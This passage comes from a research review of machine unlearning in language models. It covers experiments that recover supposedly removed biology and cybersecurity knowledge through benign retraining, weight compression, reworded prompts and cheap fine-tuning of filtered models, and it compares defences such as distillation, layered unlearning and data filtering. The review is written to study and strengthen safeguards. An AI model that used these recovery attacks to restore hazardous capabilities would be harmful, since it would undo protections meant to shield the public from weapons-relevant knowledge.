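In both experiments, more than 70% of such attempts succeeded when the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder as unlearning continued, and longer retraining did not always help. In a simplified setting, Hu and colleagues found that retraining on one keyword brings back another more easily if the two were strongly correlated in the original data.

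In another of their experiments, a model had memorised passages from one of the novels and then unlearned them. Retraining it on GPT-4's general descriptions of the main characters brought back exact wording from the novel. Such descriptions may help a model guess the plot, but they can hardly teach it the author's sentences, so this text must have survived in the weights.

The results for hazardous biology are less clear. Hu and colleagues had GPT use public articles to write general background paragraphs on the subjects of 15 WMDP questions, without direct answers. After unlearning, they retrained Zephyr-7B on these paragraphs and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 70 questions. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

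Background knowledge can help a model work out an answer, so these facts are less independent than the years or the birthdays. The unlearned model's sample answer was also partly gibberish, so some of the rise may come from the model regaining the ability to write sensible sentences about biology. The scores show that harmless text can undo much of the visible effect of unlearning, but not how much of the specific knowledge was in the weights all along.

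#### Similar sentences on other subjects

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text related to the forgotten material has much less of an advantage in restoring it than *BLUR* had reported. In the earlier comparison, each model trained once through its text collection, so models with larger collections received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless filler text that designers use, worked about as well as text about the characters.

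They suspected that sentence structure mattered more than subject. To measure the similarity of two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$, they counted the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

For example, "was born in 1965" and "was born in 1936" both have 16 characters and differ in two of them, so their similarity is 0.875.

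Yoon and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten authors from TOFU, then tested whether it could still give an author's full name from details such as the place and date of birth. They retrained one copy on other questions about the same authors, and another on full-name questions about different authors. The retraining questions had an average similarity to the test material of 0.23 for the first copy and 0.45 for the second.

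Retraining on the second set consistently recovered more names under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set needed only a few updates, while the first recovered nothing however long the retraining lasted, even though it contains the forgotten names. The model could be retrained on the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City and still fail to name the author born there. This may be partly because the retraining questions gave the name and asked for details, while the test gave details and asked for the name.

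The experiment suggests that these methods had mostly taught the model to avoid one kind of answer to one kind of question. Training on the same kind of question with other names reversed this, and the model produced the original names again. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning. In their tests, this made forgetting faster, reduced the damage to other abilities and greatly limited how much the model recovered after training on harmless text. It is unclear whether this removed the names from the weights or only made them harder to recover with such training.

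This finding also helps interpret the birthday results. The birthday questions all had the same structure, in both retraining and testing. If shared structure drives recovery, these facts should have been among the easiest to bring back. They didn't come back under two methods, and this is harder to explain as a weakness of the test.

But models also learned about the TOFU authors through fine-tuning, and some of that knowledge returned after unlearning. Learning a fact late in training evidently doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. Each TOFU author has 20 related questions, while each birthday is an isolated fact, and the experiments also used different models and pushed the unlearning to different extents.

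### Looking for answers without further training

A test that involves no training can't teach the model anything. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap ran such tests on public models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) gives the main figures. Accuracy on the usual multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

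A model without the knowledge would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if right answers tend to sound more natural. A majority is well above that rate. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form this comparison doesn't detect.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how unlearning hides knowledge. In the models that did best on the usual test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before unlearning, adding noise that disrupted the answer. Under gradient ascent and some other methods, the models seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. If restoring a neuron means copying back its original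 weights, a little of the knowledge could return with them, but a small group of neurons is unlikely to contain most of what a model knows about a subject.

*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes experiments in which storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision brought back much of the lost knowledge. Compression can't teach a model new facts, which suggests that this knowledge was still in the weights.

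Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how often reworded requests bring out unlearned facts, and Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented their work. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

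In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a Llama model with three billion weights about the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then had it unlearn two of them. They asked 40 questions about these two authors, each with eight kinds of prompt. On average, the prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time before unlearning, 84.3% after unlearning with RMU, and between 72.8% and 75.3% after three other methods. RMU also had the lowest score of the four methods on the standard measure of forgetting.

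A second model rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success, so a response could succeed without giving the complete answer. A person checked ten responses and agreed with the model's verdict on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that had been counted as successes. Gupta and colleagues describe the measure as useful but imperfect.

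Some of the answers are also easy to guess. In the highlighted example, the model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his name already suggests. A response that named Paris instead, but otherwise repeated the reference sentence, would still share about 70% of its words with that sentence. The second model's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with a measure of shared wording, but that correlation is limited evidence that the ratings track facts.

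The ratings were only weakly correlated between unlearning methods (−0.02 to 0.29). If a few easily guessed questions explained the results, the same questions should have succeeded after every method.

Translated questions succeeded far less often. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, only 2.95% of the responses shared enough wording with the reference answers to pass, and none of those in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese did. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would also have failed, so the low figure is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

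Whether the fall from 87.5% to 72.8% is small depends on how a model that had never seen the biographies would score with the same prompts and the same lenient threshold. As with the recovery rate, this baseline is missing. If that model scored 20%, unlearning would have closed about a fifth of the gap between full knowledge and none, but if it scored 60%, unlearning would have closed more than half.

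## Why correct outputs do not show that a capability is gone

An unlearned model usually behaves differently from a model that never learned the material. It may write gibberish about biology, or pick the right option less often than random guessing would. Perhaps the knowledge comes back so easily only because the unlearning was crude, and a method that exactly matched the outputs of a model that never learned the material would also remove the underlying knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested this idea under ideal conditions, where they had such a model to copy.

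### Copying an oracle

In their main experiment, the models had to keep English and lose Korean. It had five steps.

1. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean.
2. They trained an oracle model of the same design on English only.
3. They trained the reference model further, on text in both languages, to give the same probabilities as the oracle.
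4. They trained a network with random starting weights to do the same.
5. They fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps and tracked the loss on Korean text that they had held back.

To make a student copy the oracle, they minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. If the oracle gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the student gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

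$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the oracle splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.74 bits. It is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. The divergence fell close to zero for both students, so their outputs on English and Korean were almost the same as the oracle's.

Lee and colleagues made the fine-tuning attack strong by trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point in training. Each run used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text in pretraining. The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did at every learning rate. The student that began with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

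The two students had the same design, teacher and training text, and almost the same outputs. Only their starting weights differed, so the fast relearning must come from something that pretraining left in the weights. That something might not be knowledge of Korean, since the trained student had also trained on more text and might have become quicker at learning anything. But the random student had trained on about twice as much text as the oracle and relearned no faster, which suggests that the amount of training matters little. Fine-tuning all three models on a third language would directly test whether the trained student's advantage is specific to Korean.

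A parallel experiment on removing multiplication and division, using a model with 300 million weights, gave the same result. But the numbers multiplied went only up to 20, so the multiplication table had 400 entries, and a network could have memorised it without learning a general procedure. The language models were also weak. Their loss on English implies that they typically gave the right token a probability of 0.7%, so "Korean" here probably means the common patterns of written Korean more than an ability to converse in it.

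### How equal outputs can hide unequal weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be how strongly the early layers detect some pattern in Korean, and let $v$ be how strongly the output layer uses it, so that the score of the right continuation is

$$z = uv$$

A suppressed model has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so it still detects the pattern but ignores it. A fresh model has $u = 0.01$ and $v = 0$, so it barely detects the pattern. If the score should be 1, both models give 0 instead, and no test of outputs can distinguish them.

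Now train both on the loss $\tfrac12(1-z)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step changes the weights by

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(1-uv)\,u, \qquad u \leftarrow u + 0.1\,(1-uv)\,v$$

The first step raises the suppressed model's score to 0.1 and the fresh model's to 0.00001. The suppressed model passes a score of 0.5 after 6 steps, while the fresh model needs 56. Both models start with the same error, but the size of the correction to $v$ depends on $u$, which cannot be determined from the outputs. Setting $v$ to zero is a very small example of what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper around a capability that still works.

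### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The student with random weights learned the oracle's English without gaining a head start in Korean. A developer who wants to use distillation to remove a capability needs a different teacher, because the developer has no oracle. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods (gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU) to the reference model and distilled the result into a new network of the same size.

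Entropy maximisation shows most clearly why the student doesn't learn Korean. It raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 5.0 to 17.9 bits per token, close to the 18.0 bits of a model that gives equal probability to each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. The loss on English rose by less than 0.1 bits. The student then trained on text in both languages, but it learned only from the teacher's probabilities, never from the actual next token, and on Korean text those probabilities contained almost no information about Korean.

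The distilled models relearned much more slowly than their unlearned teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still answered some multiplication and division problems correctly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how well the teacher balances forgetting the target capability with keeping the others. If a teacher gives 42 even a slightly higher probability than other answers to 6 × 7, a student that copies its probabilities can learn the right answer.

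This method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step has to distinguish wanted from unwanted text. Data filtering requires classifying all the pretraining data. The developer does have to train a whole new network, but this adds little expense if they already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one to reduce running costs.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee's personal account of the work, connects the result to research on subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passed a behavioural trait to a student through seemingly unrelated data, but only if both had started from the same weights. Lee also proposes that distillation might remove unsafe traits that a deceptive model's outputs conceal. He calls his explanation for this speculative, and the experiments on Korean and arithmetic do not test it.

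### Damaging the weights to save computation

UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, is a cheaper version that starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a fresh network. If $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network, the copy has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

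With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains 6% of a random one. Setting both to 1 replaces every weight with a random value. Lee and colleagues then distilled the original unlearned model into the partly randomized copy until the copy recovered 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material, or had gone through the pretraining text once.

More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That saving is modest for a technique meant to avoid retraining, so the reduction in labelling may be its greater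 advantage.

The noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise also worked. This is surprising, because shrinking destroys no information. Dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the unlearned model. The capability must therefore disappear during the distillation, presumably because training rebuilds only the abilities that the teacher shows. If so, how long the distillation runs matters as much as how badly the weights are damaged beforehand.

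Lee and colleagues got similar results when they applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge tested by WMDP. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and added no noise. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether they started with RMU or with entropy maximisation. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 49%, and the overall trade-off between forgetting and retention was about the same as for other methods. With $\alpha = 0.6$, which had worked well in the small models, MMLU accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

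Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's pretraining, while the small models had needed between 20% and 35% of theirs. This explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would be very expensive, because 20% of Gemma's two trillion tokens is more than a thousand times what they used.

### An inhibitor that depends on context

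Oracle matching traces fast relearning to the weights but does not identify what in them causes it. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks certain answers in certain contexts. If one inhibitor covers everything in the forget set, retraining on any part of that set will disable it and bring back the rest. This would explain why Deeb and Roger recovered facts that their retraining data did not contain.

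If the account is correct, several inhibitors should also be harder to disable than one. To create several, Qian and colleagues split the WMDP questions at random into groups A, B and C. They trained the model Zephyr-7B to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. Group A should then have its own inhibitor as well as those it shares with the other groups. Retraining on C would disable only the inhibitor that covers all three groups, so A would stay blocked.

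Retraining on C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU, but only to 26%, about the level of guessing, after layered RMU. Layered RMU gave no such protection in the other direction. Retraining on A raised accuracy on C to 50%, compared with 45% after ordinary RMU.

Few other accounts would predict this asymmetry. A also goes through the most unlearning, which might be enough to protect it, but Qian and colleagues say that ordinary unlearning does not reach the same result however long it runs. A second unlearning method, SimNPO, produced a barrier that worked partly in both directions. The inhibitor account allows for this, because the later stages might create separate or shared inhibitors, but it did not predict which kind each method would create.

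Part of the barrier seems to depend on the question format. When Qian and colleagues retrained the layered RMU model on plain text related to C instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on A rose to 36%. Retraining on plain text about B raised it to 44%, compared with 31% for questions. Plain text was the stronger attack on RMU, so tests that use only questions may make a method look more robust than it is.

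Layered unlearning requires each new group to be distinguishable from all the others, so the number of pairs to separate grows with the square of the number of groups. It also does little against someone who has material from group A, and a real collection of texts on a hazardous subject would probably include some from every group.

### Changes in the directions that training restores first

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* gives a geometric explanation. It uses principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a layer's activity by how much the activity varies along them from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few directions account for most of the variation on the text to be forgotten. The paper calls these the dominant components and the rest minor components.

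Suppose that the activity is $h_o$ in the original model, $h_u$ after unlearning and $h_r$ after relearning. The share of the change along direction $v_k$ that relearning reverses is then

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k \rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k \rangle}$$

Ordinary unlearning mostly changed activity along dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but it reversed much less of the change along minor components.

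A simplified model of training, which treats the network as nearly linear, accounts for the difference. After $T$ steps of relearning, it gives

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant. If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps.

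If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it changes the minor components. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant components from the activity before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss mainly rewards changes to the minor ones. To check whether the choice of directions matters, the researchers also tried subtracting the same number of lower-ranked or random directions. After retraining, accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with the dominant components subtracted, 36.9% with lower-ranked directions subtracted and 37.6% with random ones. For biology, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

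These differences support the account, but they are small. The paper emphasises a larger difference in how much accuracy on cybersecurity rose during retraining, which was 5.7 points for MCU and more than 17 for the alternatives. But the alternatives started below 20%, and a model without any knowledge would score 25%. A model can gain those first five points just by no longer avoiding the right answer.

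### Distance from the original weights

Lee writes in his essay that most unlearning methods leave the weights close to where they were, so the optimiser only has to reconnect what is already there. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested whether this closeness matters in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes, then tried to make them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network retrained without those pictures classified about half of them correctly, so a network that had successfully unlearned them should do about the same.

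Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on the pictures to be forgotten down to around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on only the other pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the network retrained without the forgotten pictures at 50%, so general lessons from the other pictures can't explain the recovery. When the pictures to be forgotten were typical, the unlearned networks behaved much like the retrained one, presumably because a network can classify a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture.

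Two measurements predicted which networks would resist recovery. One was the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j (\theta_{u,j} - \theta_{0,j})^2}$$

Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far unlearning had moved a network's weights, and whether the loss stays low along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Networks whose weights had moved further resisted relearning better. The researchers then added terms to the unlearning objective that push the weights away from their original values, and report that their methods resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

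This makes distance more than a correlation, but it can't be the whole cause. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, may move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes or how fast it relearns. Shrinking the weights, as UNDO does, also moves them far, but dividing them by the same factor reverses it. Moving the weights far probably helps when the process also forces the network to rebuild its computations.

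All three explanations fit the oracle-matching experiment, and they could all be true together. The trained student could have kept its Korean but suppressed it with an inhibitor, changed mainly in dominant directions, and stayed close to its starting point. The experiments so far test each explanation's own predictions, but none compares the explanations directly. One such comparison could use two unlearned models at the same distance from the original, one changed along dominant components and the other along minor ones.

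### How well the resistant methods hold up

Many methods that aim to resist relearning have lost much of their advantage under stronger tests. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with two such methods in the Korean and arithmetic experiments. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activity on unwanted text, and sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose outputs change little when the weights are disturbed. Both resisted light relearning better than 500 steps of it. On WMDP, RepNoise resisted some attacks but was much more vulnerable when the attacker first shrank all the weights by 5%. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering to make it resistant, added no resistance in image classifiers.

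MCU has done better, mainly when combined with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). CIR removes dominant components from the gradient before each update, while MCU removes them from the loss. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's percentage accuracy on the held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The base method, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers to be at right angles to the original outputs.

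| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| with both | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

With both techniques, the retrained model kept about 20% of the original's margin over guessing on questions about cybersecurity, 4% on biology and 14% on questions about years. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 1.3 points from 65.1%. Adding MCU to the other two techniques also reduced recovery in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. These results are much better than those of the older methods that Deeb and Roger tested.

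However, most of the effect comes from CIR. MCU alone lowered the scores by only one to four points, less than expected if changes along dominant components were the main reason for fast relearning. MCU can also make results worse. When it removed only two directions in the biology test, accuracy after retraining was 36.7%, higher than with CIR alone, though removing between 4 and 32 directions worked well.

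The test could be stronger. Deeb and Roger's attack retrains on multiple-choice questions, but Qian and colleagues found plain text more effective against some methods. The formula for $R_k$ also implies that changes along minor components come back slowly, not that they never do. The researchers argue separately that resistance should last because minor components vary from one sample to the next. The updates from different samples should therefore mostly cancel, and more training on related text should not restore those components. Both this argument and the formula depend on simplifying assumptions about how large networks learn.

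### The claim that cheap removal is impossible

Lee draws a much more general conclusion in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, writing that existing methods for robust removal do not work and that he suspects "that no method will", at least not efficiently. He thinks that no capability has a module of its own, so he expects removal to take more work as the amount of structure that has to change grows. He also thinks that robust removal requires damaging the model enough, but that such damage doesn't guarantee it. He accepts that suppression that takes little work may be adequate against weaker attackers, and allows for exceptions if the largest models ever become truly sparse and fully interpretable.

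In the oracle-matching experiment, small pretrained networks trained on outputs alone could still relearn the capability quickly, even though they matched the oracle almost perfectly. A better loss on the same outputs is therefore unlikely to help. But the experiment does not cover methods that act on internal activity, gradients or weights, such as MCU, CIR and the distance-based methods. Lee also acknowledges that he has no formal argument for why reconnecting the old structure must always be easiest for an optimiser.

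The biology result for MCU and CIR is the best evidence against the strong form of his claim. An edit that took little compute brought a pretrained model to within 1.4 points of guessing on facts that similar retraining had previously recovered, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by less than a point. Two ordinary methods also seem to have removed the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment, though the model had learned those through fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

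Such results are consistent with Lee's reasoning about the effort removal takes, because isolated facts may depend on very little structure. Deeb and Roger's test does not extend to skills, and it is probably a poor guide to removing a whole language. Lee and colleagues also used a different attack. They retrained directly on the lost capability and compared the speed of relearning with an oracle's, while the test of MCU measures whether retraining on some facts brings back others. A method could pass the MCU test and still leave a model that an attacker could retrain on the subject faster than one that had never been trained on it.

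The small Korean and arithmetic models would allow a direct comparison with little compute. Researchers could apply MCU and CIR to the reference models and run the same 500 steps of relearning at ten learning rates. If the edited models relearned as slowly as the oracles, Lee's claim would be wrong for those capabilities. If they relearned quickly, the success with isolated facts would look like an exception that his argument already allows.

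## Keeping a capability out, or separable, from the start

Most comparisons between unlearned models and oracles use small networks. Leaving unwanted text out of the pretraining data produces something close to an oracle, and a few teams have now done this with larger models. Their results help show how much of the difficulty of removing a capability comes from waiting until after pretraining.

### Filtering whole documents

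In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out the biology that WMDP tests. They had another model list key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

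The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored near chance when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to the text of each answer. They scored somewhat higher when the prompt listed the options and they had to pick one.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, while earlier defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects.

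The filter's list of terms came from the papers the test questions were based on, an advantage a developer might not have. But the attack also used those papers, so it was well targeted too.

One attack, which optimised small disturbances to the models' internal activity, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but did not raise scores on the version without visible options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbances brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, a similar attack could raise an unlearned model's score without revealing hidden knowledge.

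Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a chatbot write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. They had not learned the specific facts, but they could still read a scientific text. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstract with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search the web and easily find the missing facts.

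A filter may also remove only part of a capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained models without it. The models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and useful capabilities survived. On a test with four options, where chance is 25%, this drop would take a model from 55% to about 45%. The classifier may have missed some of the harmful text, or the models may have worked out some of the answers from permitted text.

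### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents means either discarding useful text along with an unwanted paragraph or leaving that paragraph in the training data. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

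Their simpler method changes only the pretraining loss. A classifier gives each token a mark $k_t$, which is 0 if the token is medical and 1 otherwise, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One method leaves the medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. This removes more information but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

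For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared each with unfiltered models trained with less computation. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens, and about 1/30 to match the model trained on filtered documents.

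These ratios look more dramatic than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose it falls as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $C$ is the computation. Dividing $C$ by 7,000 then raises the loss by 56%, and dividing it by 30 raises it by 19%. The exponent here is only an example, but the tests of medical knowledge also show a large effect. The models with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to ordinary health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct.

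Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. This roughly agrees with the result for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which resisted such fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with post-training defences.

The models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though they knew less medicine. In earlier experiments, by contrast, filtering out toxic text could make a model harder to train to behave well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require such knowledge. If so, filtering would work for only some of the things developers want to prevent.

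### A filter undone for about eighty dollars

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of filtering pretraining data could be easy to undo. Their study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, was published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They trained models that read proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in hidden ones. Such a model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

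Protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights were trained with and without viral proteins in the data. The strictest filter, which also excluded close relatives of viral proteins, removed 4.8% of the entries. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. As in the language experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

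Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then closed the gap at every size. For the largest model, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost at 47 to 79 dollars, assuming a suitable chip costs 4 dollars an hour. Matching the unfiltered model's predictions of mutation effects took only about 5 to 7 exaFLOPs.

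This seems to contradict the success of *Deep Ignorance*, but the attack on the language models was not large either. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion weights come to

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

or about 13 exaFLOPs. The table compares the two attacks. The computation for the language model and the number of tokens for the protein model come from this rule of thumb.

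| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text, 6.9 billion weights | Proteins, 3 billion weights |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Computation, in exaFLOPs | 13 | 14 to 24 |
| Data for the attack | 24,453 biology papers | The removed viral sequences |
| Result | Filtered model resisted | Viral sequence prediction fully recovered |

The protein model thus received about three or four times as many tokens as the language models, with less than half as many weights. The compute needed for recovery also rose with size, from 4 or 5 exaFLOPs at 650 million weights to 14 to 24 at 3 billion. If it kept rising at that rate, a protein model with 6.9 billion weights would need roughly 25 to 60 exaFLOPs. That is more than the language models received, so a longer attack might have succeeded against them too. O'Brien and colleagues say that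 10,000 steps is not a very large amount, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the language filter would cost about 50 dollars, the price of one of the original fine-tuning runs. But the filter's effects persisted at the end of those runs, so the true cost is probably higher, by an unknown amount.

The attackers' data also differed. In the protein study, they had the sequences that the filter had removed, most of which are public. The language filter removed about 8% of the documents, or about 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length, and the attackers put back less than 1% of that. Most of the removed text was probably harmless, but it may have included background knowledge that makes the papers easier to learn from.

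For some subjects, finding the text could cost far more than the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that building WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to collect. The same isn't true of protein sequences, which anyone can download, or of subjects covered by published papers.

The kind of capability may also matter. Related proteins have similar sequences, so learning some of them helps a model predict others. The language models were tested on particular facts, and learning one fact often helps little with another. No one has run both attacks at the same scale with equally complete data, so the relative importance of these differences is uncertain.

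Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The filtered model had never seen a viral protein, so it can't have been recovering hidden knowledge of them. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. Without a filtered model for comparison, someone running a relearning test would have mistaken this new learning for recovery.

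Even perfect unlearning of viral proteins would offer no more protection than filtering them out of the training data, which in this case cost about 80 dollars to undo. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the missing data. They found some evidence that controlling data could help, because models that lacked only certain viral families became worse mainly at those families and did not make up for the gap by learning from others.

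### Routing what a model learns

Filtering makes a capability unavailable to everyone, including researchers with a good reason to use it, and it depends on finding nearly all the unwanted text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the text but lets it update only chosen weights. The developer can then delete those weights before release.

The version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, called selective gradient masking or SGTM, works as follows.

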